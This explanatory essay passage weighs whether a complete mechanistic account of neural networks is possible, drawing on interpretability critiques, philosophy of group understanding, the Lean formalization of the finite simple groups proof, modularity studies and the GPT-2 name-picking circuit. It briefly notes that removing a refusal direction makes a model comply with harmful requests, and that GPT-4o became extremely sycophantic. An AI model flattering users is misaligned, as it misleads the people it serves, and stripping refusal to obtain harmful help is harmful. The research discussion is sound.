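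Another worry is that researchers will favor practical results over understanding because practical results are easier to measure. A method might reveal a lot about a model and still perform worse than a simple probe on a practical task. Nanda replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, if one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, and it does.

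Such predictions can test explanations of one behaviour at a time, but they don't measure how much of the network remains unexplained. Nanda wants to judge ambitious projects, too, by practical tasks rather than by how closely they reproduce activations. Researchers might then explain much more of a network and get no credit, because the additional parts didn't matter for any chosen task. But if years of additional explanation never improved anyone's predictions, that would be a good reason to doubt that researchers had gained real understanding.

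The Sonnet 4.5 audit doesn't fully support Nanda's advice either. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the audit, usually explores a question freely. According to Nanda, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

If Nanda is right, most interpretability researchers who want to make AI safer should work on something other than a complete account. But this doesn't settle whether a complete account is possible. A scientist who is willing to wait longer for results, or who only wants to know how networks work, could accept all of this evidence and still look for one.

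### Networks as complex systems

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Hiscott are more doubtful about the goal itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. People often cannot explain even their own decisions. A driver may choose one parking space over the next because of many small influences, without being able to name any of them.

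Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind, which is what people want, probably can't capture a leading model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation of about a paragraph would take up less than a kilobyte, making it at least a billion times shorter. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, people could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

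However, a complete account can be long. Programmers can work on an operating system without holding all its code in mind, and an explanation of a network could fill many volumes if people could find and understand the parts they needed. The number of weights also does not determine how long the explanation has to be. Lillicrap and Kording describe attempts to compress image-recognition networks with millions of weights, in which researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The original networks were therefore larger than necessary, but people could not understand even the compressed ones.

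Hendrycks and Hiscott make the stronger argument that any summary has to omit something, and is likely to omit unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases that matter for safety. Nanda similarly thinks that networks seem to have some clear structure that accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest.

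In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly. Other parts of the model must therefore also have mattered, so the explanation was incomplete even for a close variation of the task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. One reason to work at this level is that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so studying individual components may reveal less than studying how they are organised. This approach proved useful in the later Sonnet 4.5 audit, where steering worked without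 an account of the circuits involved.

But a top-down description is also a summary, so it can miss exceptions too. A direction that usually tracks honesty may fail in the unusual situation where someone needs it. The argument about exceptions is a reason to distrust any short explanation, and doesn't by itself favour high-level ones.

Comparisons with physics can also make high-level explanations look easier than they are. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and retain little trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording point out that brain cells may all be different and may carry traces of everything since birth. A trained network's weights are more like brain cells than atoms, because training gives each weight its own value and those values store what the network has learned. High-level quantities might predict some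 of the network's behaviour very well, but there is less reason than with a gas to expect a few of them to predict all of it.

Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, thinks the complexity argument is too pessimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts describes networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Potts argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists have not given up on those. Potts says current methods may be inadequate, but considers that a reason to look for better ones.

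Interpretability researchers do have a big advantage over biologists, because they can rerun a network on exactly the same input and change a single activation, as Nanda explained to Wiblin. Nobody can do this with a human brain. It helps less that people built the networks, because they designed the training and not the weights. Biologists have learned an enormous amount without producing a complete account of a human being, which is a good reason to keep studying networks, but not to expect a complete account of one. Nanda also compares interpretability with biology, and accepts that networks may be too complex for people ever to understand fully.

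Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", but Potts points to practical improvements, such as better designs for state space models, a type of language model, which drew on the discovery of induction heads. Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, research on circuits played no part. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

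The complexity argument is a good case against an account that covers every exception and that one person could keep in mind. It is much weaker against a very long account shared by many people, and it is no reason to abandon explanations of particular behaviours.

### Understanding training instead

Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a complete account would be too long, but they recommend studying something else. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. The trained network is far more complex than this code, and most of the extra complexity comes from the world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No short rule produces all these facts, so a system that knows as much as a person has to store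 a great many of them.

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to illustrate the problem. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid losing. In Go, even with only 100 possible moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have long tried to capture good play in instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that strong play needs a huge number of rules, and that however many a person has learned, the remaining ones still matter.

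The balloon example may prove less than they think. A network might store many facts in a similar way, so that people could explain how it retrieves them without listing them all. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes the early layers of a language model as roughly a database, in which "Eiffel Tower" retrieves information about Paris. Someone could describe how the database works and look up individual entries when necessary. Go is a harder case because nobody has found a similar division between a short method for judging positions and a long list of facts.

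Lillicrap and Kording also say they would change their minds if researchers could write a powerful network directly, without training it. A suitable language for describing trained networks should make this possible. After their 2019 paper, researchers wrote curve detectors by hand, which meets the test for a small part of one network, but nobody has done the same for a whole powerful network. Lillicrap and Kording accept that it may eventually be possible, that someone might prove it impossible, and that only a superhuman AI might ever understand such a network.

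If critics of seeking a complete account are right, people will never have a compact account of a network that performs a complex task. They could still understand the training code that produced it, but that is not enough to predict what the finished network will do. ARC knew how it had trained its 432-weight network but still could not fully explain the method it used. A useful theory would have to connect the code and the data to the resulting behaviour.

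In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to develop such theories. They criticise a "fix it in post" attitude, a film industry term for leaving problems to the editing stage. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased.

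Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training finishes, change it while training continues, and eventually design training to produce it. Researchers can already predict a model's average error quite well from its size and the computing power used to train it. Most other predictions are much harder. Nobody can reliably say which passages a large model will memorise without training it first. Nor does anyone know what share of women the training images would need for an image generator to show women in a given profession at a chosen rate.

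Studying how a network developed can also correct mistakes about the finished network. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, so they looked like a good starting point for interpretation. Later research found that these neurons harmed performance and explained them as leftovers from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have thought they were important. In another study, researchers changed the point in training at which a language model developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and confirmed that this development led to a later jump in its grammatical ability.

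Developmental interpretability tries to explain such changes mathematically, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. In simpler statistical models, one setting of the adjustable numbers fits best, and more data narrows the plausible settings around it. Neural networks often have no single best setting. In ARC's two-neuron network, doubling the weights that carry the input and B into A, and halving the weights that carry A into B and the scores, would make A always twice as large but leave every answer the same. Any other positive factor would work too, so infinitely many settings are equally good.

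Networks like this may learn in stages, changing suddenly from one type of solution to another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains how researchers use the theory. They replace the real training process with an idealised one that weighs all possible settings against the data, work out what stages to expect, and check the predictions on real networks. One prediction is that a training example's influence on a model should sometimes rise and fall as training moves between stages.

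*Patterning* (2026) tries to use this knowledge to control what a network learns. In one experiment, a small network learns to check whether brackets balance, which it can do with either of two algorithms. The researchers could select which algorithm it learned by using the theory to choose the training data. This is encouraging, but the experiments used small models, and the match between the idealised process and real training remains a hypothesis. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines larger models.

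Researchers can study training without abandoning the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes developmental interpretability as seeking both a basic theory of learning and a rigorous foundation for interpretability. Biderman and colleagues count research on how circuits form among the most promising work in their programme. They accept that developers need short-term safeguards, but argue that patching finished models will never prevent the underlying problems from arising.

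Differences between training runs give a reason to doubt that a theory of training could replace the study of individual networks. Networks trained with the same code and data can learn different mechanisms if their random starting weights differ. In one study, the general mechanisms stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, while the particular neurons involved changed considerably. A complete account of one network would therefore include many details that matter little for understanding others. But in some experiments the mechanisms themselves differed between training runs, and so did the networks' behaviour in unusual cases. A developer who knew everything about the training recipe might still have to look inside the finished network to find out which mechanism it had learned.

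## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

A complete account of a large network could fill many volumes, and probably no one person could master them all. A team of researchers might still understand the network together, if a group can understand something that none of its members does. Philosophers have debated this question mostly in relation to science, where research often depends on specialists who know little about each other's fields.

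### What understanding requires

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) sets out three minimal requirements for understanding. To understand why a glass shattered when it fell off a table, a person needs a representation of what happened and of the reasons for it, such as the hard floor and the brittleness of glass. The representation has to be right, and the person has to grasp how the reasons relate to the event. Meeting these requirements may not be enough. Understanding also comes in degrees, and someone who knows more of the reasons, or more of the connections between them, understands better.

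Philosophers disagree most about grasping. Boyd draws on Alison Hills, who takes it to mean having enough control over some information to do some or all of six things with it. ARC's two-neuron network, which picks the smaller of two numbers, can illustrate all six.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the algebra when a colleague presents it |
| Explain in one's own words | Say that the network compares the numbers by subtracting them |
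| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Work out from the scores, b − a and a − b, that the network picks the smaller number |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Work out that the network would pick the larger number if the scores had the opposite signs |
| Give the right reasons for the conclusion | Use the scores to explain why the network picks the smaller number |
| Give the right reasons for a similar conclusion | Explain why an altered copy picks the larger number |

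In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) argues that understanding consists only of abilities, such as being able to redo a piece of algebra when the signs change. Someone who had only memorised the algebra could repeat it but would be stuck when that happened. Nobody can look into Euclid's mind to check that he had the right thoughts about geometry, so people who say he understood it must be judging by what he could do. This definition is easy to apply to groups because researchers can test what a group can do without finding a group mind.

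Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, thinks that understanding a phenomenon requires endorsing a theory of it as well as being able to use that theory. A science teacher who denies that people are changing the climate could still learn the standard theory, answer students' questions with it and draw correct conclusions from it. Malfatti would say that this teacher understands the theory but not climate change, because the teacher doesn't endorse the theory as a good guide to what is happening.

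### Individuals, majorities and groups

People often talk as if groups understand things. Boyd quotes a report in which a neuroscientist says that a working group at the US National Institutes of Health understands how the culture of science enables harassment. On the individual view, only individual people understand, and remarks like this are figures of speech. On the majority view, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On the group view, a group's understanding doesn't depend only on whether its members understand, so a group could understand something that no member does. If nobody can master a complete account of a network, a team can understand the whole network only if the group view is correct.

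The majority view has problems even in simple cases. Boyd imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption. In this example either cause would have been enough to bring Rome down, so each historian partly understands the event. But the pair cannot offer a consistent explanation, agree on what follows from it, or give a clear answer to anyone who asks. Boyd concludes that the group does not understand why Rome fell, even though both members do. Two interpretability researchers could be in the same position if either of two circuits could produce a network's behaviour and each researcher insisted on a different circuit.

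It is also unclear what the group should vote on. Suppose there are two reasons for an event. In a group of three, one member accepts only the first reason, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. If the group votes on each reason separately, it accepts both. But the full explanation would lose a vote, because only one member believes that the event happened for both reasons. A supporter of the majority view would have to say which vote counts, and why.

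### Grasping by relying on each other

Some achievements are hard to credit to any individual. Boyd discusses a case that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described in 1995, in which the crew of the USS Palau had to work together to anchor the ship safely after a serious malfunction. Hutchins gave much of the credit to the seamanship of the bridge crew, especially the navigator. But he wrote that nobody on the bridge could have done it alone, including the captain, the navigator and the chief who supervised the navigation team. Some of the thinking happened in parallel, some required coordination, and some happened partly outside anyone's head.

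The crew seems to have known how to do something that no member knew how to do. Boyd argues that a similar case can be made for understanding, because groups also explain things. A laboratory can report that a drug works and say why. But the ship is weaker evidence for understanding than for knowledge, because the crew could have brought it in safely without being able to explain, even together, how all their contributions combined.

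A group can easily hold correct information that no member has in full. It is harder to see how the group could grasp that information if no member does. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping, and his solution starts from physical grasping. A man falls into a river, and a friend throws him a rope but can't hold it against the current. Three more people take hold, and together they pull him out. Boyd suggests that a group grasps an explanation in much the same way. The conclusion and the reasons for it must be present somewhere in the group. The members must also rely on each other, which means recognising that they are contributing to a shared goal that none of them could reach alone.

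A group understands something only if its members rely on one another. If the first friend is a bodybuilder who could manage alone, and the others just pretend to pull, only the bodybuilder has the grip. Similarly, if one student does all the work on a group project, only that student understands the result.

Boyd then compares two garages with equally skilled specialists. In the first, each car passes from specialist to specialist, and the mechanics trust each other's work. In the second, they work haphazardly, distrust each other and keep rechecking their colleagues' work. If a car made an odd noise because of a combination of brake and wheel alignment problems, either garage would get rid of the noise. But only the mechanics in the first garage, who talk to each other, could work out what caused it, tell the owner and recognise a similar problem later. Boyd says that only their garage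 understands the problem.

One objection is that a group might produce understanding without having it, as when someone consults several experts and puts together what they say. Boyd replies that no mechanic ends up understanding the whole repair, so the understanding must belong to the garage. This assumes that someone or something does understand the whole repair. Someone who thinks only individuals can understand could say that the garage contains only several people who each understand part of a car and cooperate well.

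The comparison with the rope also makes distributed grasping look easier than it is. When several people pull on a rope, their efforts add up whether or not anyone knows how, but explanations do not combine by themselves. A thousand researchers could recognise that they share a goal and that none of them could reach it alone, without anyone having worked out how their findings fit together. Boyd could answer that the connections are among the reasons the group must have. But then the group's grasp depends heavily on whoever knows the connections, and mutual reliance explains less of it.

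### Testing a group by its answers

Delarivière would credit a group with understanding if treating it as a single thinker, with its own beliefs and aims, helps to predict or explain what it does. To show when this is useful, he imagines very different groups that do equally well on the same demanding exam.

Delarivière imagines different groups filling in an exam paper. In one class, people chosen arbitrarily each add their own answers. Some are experts, so some of the answers are right, but the paper reads like the work of many people, and treating the class as one thinker explains nothing. In another class, every answer is one that most members agree on. This paper is consistent, but the members' own opinions predict it just as well as treating the class as one thinker would, so "the class understands" is only shorthand. In a third case, everyone on a planet acts as one neuron in an expert's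 brain, and the planet fills in an enormous exam paper. What these people think about the questions makes no direct difference to the answers, and trying to predict the answers by following each person would be hopeless. Delarivière argues that anyone who would say the expert understands the subject should either say the same of the planet or explain the relevant difference.

Real groups are somewhere in between. If one member answers all the theoretical questions and another does all the exercises, it is easy to tell whose understanding is behind each answer. This becomes harder as the group divides questions into smaller tasks and its members influence each other's work. Giving an answer that no member would have given isn't enough to show that the group understands something its members don't. If one person thinks that 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and the group averages their answers,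 it gets 5, but it is obvious where the 5 came from. Delarivière leaves open whether any real group understands something that none of its members does.

For someone who wants to use a complete account of a network, the important part of this test is whether the team can answer questions about the whole network. How easily an observer can trace the answers to individuals affects only who gets the credit. A team that kept excellent records might count less as a group that understands, because its answers would be easier to trace, but they would be just as good.

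Malfatti also thinks that a group can understand something its members don't. In her account, people understand a phenomenon through a representation of it, such as a theory, a model or a map. The representation has to be a source of accurate information for someone with the right skills, and people have to be able to reason with it and endorse it on good grounds. She imagines a group of science teachers who all privately deny human-caused climate change. While preparing for a school event, they agree that as a group they will explain and reason from the standard theory, because they recognise the scientific community's opinion as evidence that the group can't ignore. Malfatti concludes that the group endorses the theory, and so understands climate change, while none of the teachers does.

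She contrasts them with a panel of experts who disagree about the nature of COVID-19. They have to recommend a treatment quickly, so they adopt everyone's second-choice account, which happens to be right. It is much less clear that this panel understands the disease, since another way of deciding could easily have led it to a wrong account.

The example of the teachers shows at most that a group can be committed to a theory that its members reject. Each teacher can explain the whole theory, so the example doesn't help much with a network too large for any one person to master. Malfatti acknowledges this in a note, and suggests changing the example so that the group can do things that no member could do alone. A team studying a large network would need such abilities, but her original example doesn't show how a group could have them.

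### Community understanding as loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, think philosophers can explain how scientists depend on each other without supposing that communities understand anything. They treat a sentence like "the neuroscientific community understands hunger's effects on aggression" as loose talk. The sentence is appropriate if at least one neuroscientist understands these effects, partly because of the community, and has communicated this understanding in the way the community expects, usually by publishing it. They call their view fictionalism because such a sentence can be useful even if it is literally false.

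In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the planets orbit the Sun, at a time when most astronomers rejected it. Khalifa and Goldberg would still accept the sentence "The astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543", because one astronomer understood them and had published his work.

Khalifa and Goldberg agree that scientists depend heavily on each other. One paragraph on hunger and aggression in a 2020 review article, for example, draws on 12 publications with 67 co-authors. But depending on others does not create a group that understands. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the company that designed it, and nobody would say that the two together know the temperature. Khalifa and Goldberg also imagine a laboratory team whose thermometer posts its readings on a website. If nobody on the team ever looks at the website or the thermometer, the team is in a position to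 know the temperature but doesn't know it.

The same reasoning would apply to a huge archive of correct explanations that nobody had read. The archive would put people in a position to understand a network, but nobody would understand the network yet. Khalifa and Goldberg discuss only whole disciplines and fields, and take no position on laboratories or other small groups. They claim only that their view does at least as well as its rivals.

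### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a mathematical explanation that is too long for one person. A group here is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985) gives the same length.

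Daniel Gorenstein, one of the mathematicians involved, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), mathematicians then found that parts were still missing, and in 2004 they filled a crucial gap with another 1,221 pages. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that a group of mathematicians was part way through rewriting the proof.

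In October 2026 Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, released the first complete version of the proof written so that a computer can check every step. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in the programming language Lean. The new version has about 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many errors in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 problems that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

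The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. The theorem classifies the groups that are "unbalanced", as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. An involution is a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, such as a half-turn. The elements of a group that commute with an involution form a smaller group inside it. Each of these groups has an "odd part", its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. The whole group is unbalanced if, for some involution, the odd part of the smaller group does not lie inside the odd part of the whole.

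The mathematician John Walter published a proof of this theorem in 1986, but it relied on a false assertion. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), names the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample to that assertion. The theorem is true, and Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the proof with a new result, building on a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

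For about 40 years, mathematicians had a correct list and a partly wrong explanation of why it was complete. If people can understand something despite some mistakes, as Boyd thinks, the mathematicians still understood a great deal about why it was complete. But anyone who relied on Walter's proof was right about the Unbalanced Group Theorem partly by luck, rather like the COVID-19 panel. The repair is some evidence of the community's understanding, because some members knew the subject well enough to help fix the proof once someone had found the flaw.

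Trust between specialists made a proof of this size possible, and it probably also helped the error survive. A mathematician who needs the Unbalanced Group Theorem can cite it without rechecking its proof, just as a brake specialist relies on the person who aligned the wheels. The list of finite simple groups was complete despite the error, so nobody could have found the error by discovering a missing group, only by checking the reasoning.

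The Lean version settles whether the proof is correct, but it does little by itself to help people understand why the theorem is true, since nobody is going to read 43.1 million lines. A map of the proof may be more useful for that. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published one alongside the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, with the main theorem at the centre and the intermediate results around it.

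### A team of 1,000 researchers

Suppose that a large network divides neatly into 1,000 parts, and that each of 1,000 researchers has correctly explained one of them. No single researcher can explain the whole network. Whether the team understands it depends on which account of understanding one adopts and on what the researchers do besides explaining their own parts.

Researchers who each study one part of a network might file their reports in an archive and leave. Or they might stay on as a working team, in which people know whose parts exchange signals with theirs and work out answers together. The team might also have a generalist who has learned enough from the others to explain in outline how the whole network produces its behaviour. None of the philosophers discusses this team, so the table extends their accounts to it.

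| Account | Archive | Working team | Working team with a generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual view | No | No | Only the generalist understands the whole, in outline |
| Majority view | No | No | No |
| Boyd | No | Yes, if the connections are known within the team | Yes, on the same condition |
| Delarivière | No | Yes, if it can answer questions about the whole and the answers are hard to trace to individuals | Yes, unless the answers are simply the generalist's |
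| Malfatti | No | Yes, if it can reason with the combined explanation and endorses it on good grounds | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Khalifa and Goldberg | No | No | Yes, as loose talk, and only in outline |

The archive falls short of group understanding on every account, even though it contains a correct explanation of every part. Separate descriptions of the parts, like those of the two neurons in ARC's network, leave out how the parts combine, which somebody also has to know.

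A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might affect each other and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these may not matter, but researchers have to find out which ones do, and they could divide the work. Boyd allows for a large laboratory in which people rely mainly on their own small team and the teams rely on each other. A laboratory organised this way could cover the direct connections between neighbouring parts of a network. But if a behaviour depends on a long chain of parts, the chain may run through parts studied by many different teams without anyone having followed all of it.

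The working team can use Hills's abilities on questions about the whole network to show that it has pieced such chains together. For example, it could predict the network's response to a new kind of input, explain the prediction, and say what would change if someone altered two distant parts at once. If the team reliably got such questions right, accepting the individual view would give people little practical reason to doubt its answers. If it could answer only questions about single parts, it would be no better than the class whose members each fill in their own answers.

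Each researcher can look for mistakes in one part, and perhaps in a neighbour's, but the team could easily end up with nobody looking for gaps. Someone else has to check whether the 1,000 explanations cover the whole network, and whether two researchers who use the same name for a feature mean the same thing by it. A generalist is well placed to notice that something is missing, but can easily miss a mistake inside one specialist's explanation, as mathematicians who knew the classification well missed Walter's. The team would therefore also need people to recheck explanations that others already trust.

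Lean can do this for mathematics because every step has to follow from earlier ones. It cannot check whether a direction in a network's activations represents refusal, but interpretability researchers can run the network to test their predictions. If a prediction were wrong, the team would know that something was missing or mistaken, much as mechanics do when they hear an odd noise. A wrong explanation that predicted the network's behaviour correctly in every test could go unnoticed for as long as Walter's mistake did.

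## Whether explanations of parts add up to an explanation of the whole

The imaginary team of 1,000 researchers had a network that divided neatly into parts. Real systems vary a lot in how neatly they divide. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, explains why this matters. It describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in complicated ways. Someone who knew every part and every law of interaction could still struggle to work out what such a system does.

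### Two watchmakers and a building

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

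Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Hora finishes about nine out of ten assemblies and loses about five parts' worth of work per interruption. Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts and loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

Simon used the story to explain why complex things in nature so often consist of parts within parts. Things that form from stable units have time to evolve. But the story doesn't show that anyone can study the units separately, since they might affect one another strongly once joined. Studying them separately also requires near-decomposability, which means that the parts of a system interact strongly within their own unit and only weakly with other units.

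Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, although the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. A person can therefore study one room over a few hours almost as if the others did not exist, but over days the other rooms matter through their average temperatures alone, so one thermometer per room is enough.

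If the network were built like Hora's watches, and each unit affected the others only as a whole, the researchers would have to study just 4,995 pairs of parts or units instead of 499,500. Simon thought that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding, because nobody could remember or calculate all the interactions.

In ARC's two-neuron network, each neuron's new value depends as strongly on the other neuron's old value as on its own. That is why correct descriptions of the individual neurons left out what the network does.

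Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability in nature applies less well to trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time, and an interruption doesn't destroy the work already done, so training can succeed without stable units. The components of a transformer also share a channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Simon found a similar exception in economies, where most industries trade mainly with a few others but consumers buy from nearly all of them. He adjusted his description to allow for consumers and still found it useful. A similar adjustment for the residual stream might work for networks, if the rest of their structure is modular enough.

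### How modular trained networks are

Researchers can measure how modular a network is by treating it as a graph of neurons joined by weights and looking for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) does this for small image classifiers and compares each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. If the original divides more cleanly than the copies, training must have arranged the weights in a more modular way than their sizes alone would produce.

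The results depended on the training images. Every network trained on pictures of clothes divided more cleanly than all its shuffled copies, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, only one in ten did, and half divided less cleanly than all their copies. The researchers called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) covers larger image networks, including some from the Inception family. In that paper, trained networks were typically more modular than networks with random starting weights, and often more modular than shuffled ones.

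A group of tightly connected neurons doesn't necessarily have its own function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that groups took on separate functions only when the connections were extremely modular. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) instead started with particular functions and searched a trained network for the weights each one needs. Ideally, a network would use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights each time it needed the same function. The modules it found did not tend to support solutions that combine simpler skills in this way, possibly because the same weights have to both send information to the right place and transform it.

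These studies suggest that trained networks have some modular structure, but much less than Simon's building. The studies are several years old, and their measurements of connections come from image networks, so they provide little evidence about the language models of 2026. Measurements that sort neurons into groups could also miss modules that share neurons.

### Parts that share neurons

Superposition makes such sharing possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) discusses a theoretical network that fits 64 separate circuits into layers of only 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight circuits start from or lead to the same neurons. A map of the connections would look tangled even though the circuits do separate jobs. Dividing the network neuron by neuron would produce parts that each belong to several circuits.

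Larger architectural units have similar problems. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, can also have several unrelated roles. Whole layers seem too coarse to be natural parts, and some representations may span several layers.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate overlapping features, but even a perfect list of features might leave out how they relate to one another. For example, the directions for January, February and March might be arranged in calendar order, and the network might use that arrangement. Sharkey and colleagues think explaining features separately may still be feasible if only the relations between neighbouring features matter, but it would be a fundamental problem if people had to know how every feature relates to every other.

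### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which was, to their knowledge, the most detailed attempt yet to reverse-engineer a complete behaviour in a transformer. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and gave it sentences that stop just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

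Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They took a head's activations from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, inserted them along one route through the model, and measured how far the score for "Mary" fell relative to the score for "John". A large fall meant the head normally sends useful information along that route. They then examined which words each head drew on and tested what it did with them. In this way they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

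| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Signal at the second "John" that this name appeared earlier, and where |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Make the name movers give less weight to "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the answer |
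| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if researchers remove the name movers |

Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The signal about the repeated name is mainly its position in the sentence. Altering the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

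This explanation describes how parts work together and accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 3.56 on average. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside the circuit with average values, 87% of that lead remained.

The circuit leaves out a lot even on this narrow task. Wang and colleagues did not explain how the S-inhibition heads select the second "John", or what the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers contribute. Their first look at the larger GPT-2 medium also suggested more complicated behaviour, since some heads that directly affected its answer did not focus on either name.

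### Misleading results from removing parts

Wang and colleagues removed all three known name movers to check whether they had missed any. The model's lead for the correct name fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Some of these heads had done similar work before the removal, while others had done something quite different.

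This is called self-repair, and it means that removing a part is a poor way to measure what the part normally does. The name movers seem unimportant if judged by the 5% drop, but they are mainly responsible for the answer in the intact model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to cope without them. They did not test this or establish how common self-repair is on other tasks.

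The effects of removing the blocks of ordinary neurons don't add up either. Removing any one block except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all the blocks after the first made it fail. Adding up the damage from removing each of the later blocks separately would greatly underestimate these blocks' combined contribution.

Heads can also work against each other. The two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, so disrupting them increases the correct name's lead over the wrong one. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty for wrong predictions during training. A complete account would have to include these heads, even though an explanation of how the model chooses "Mary" might easily omit them.

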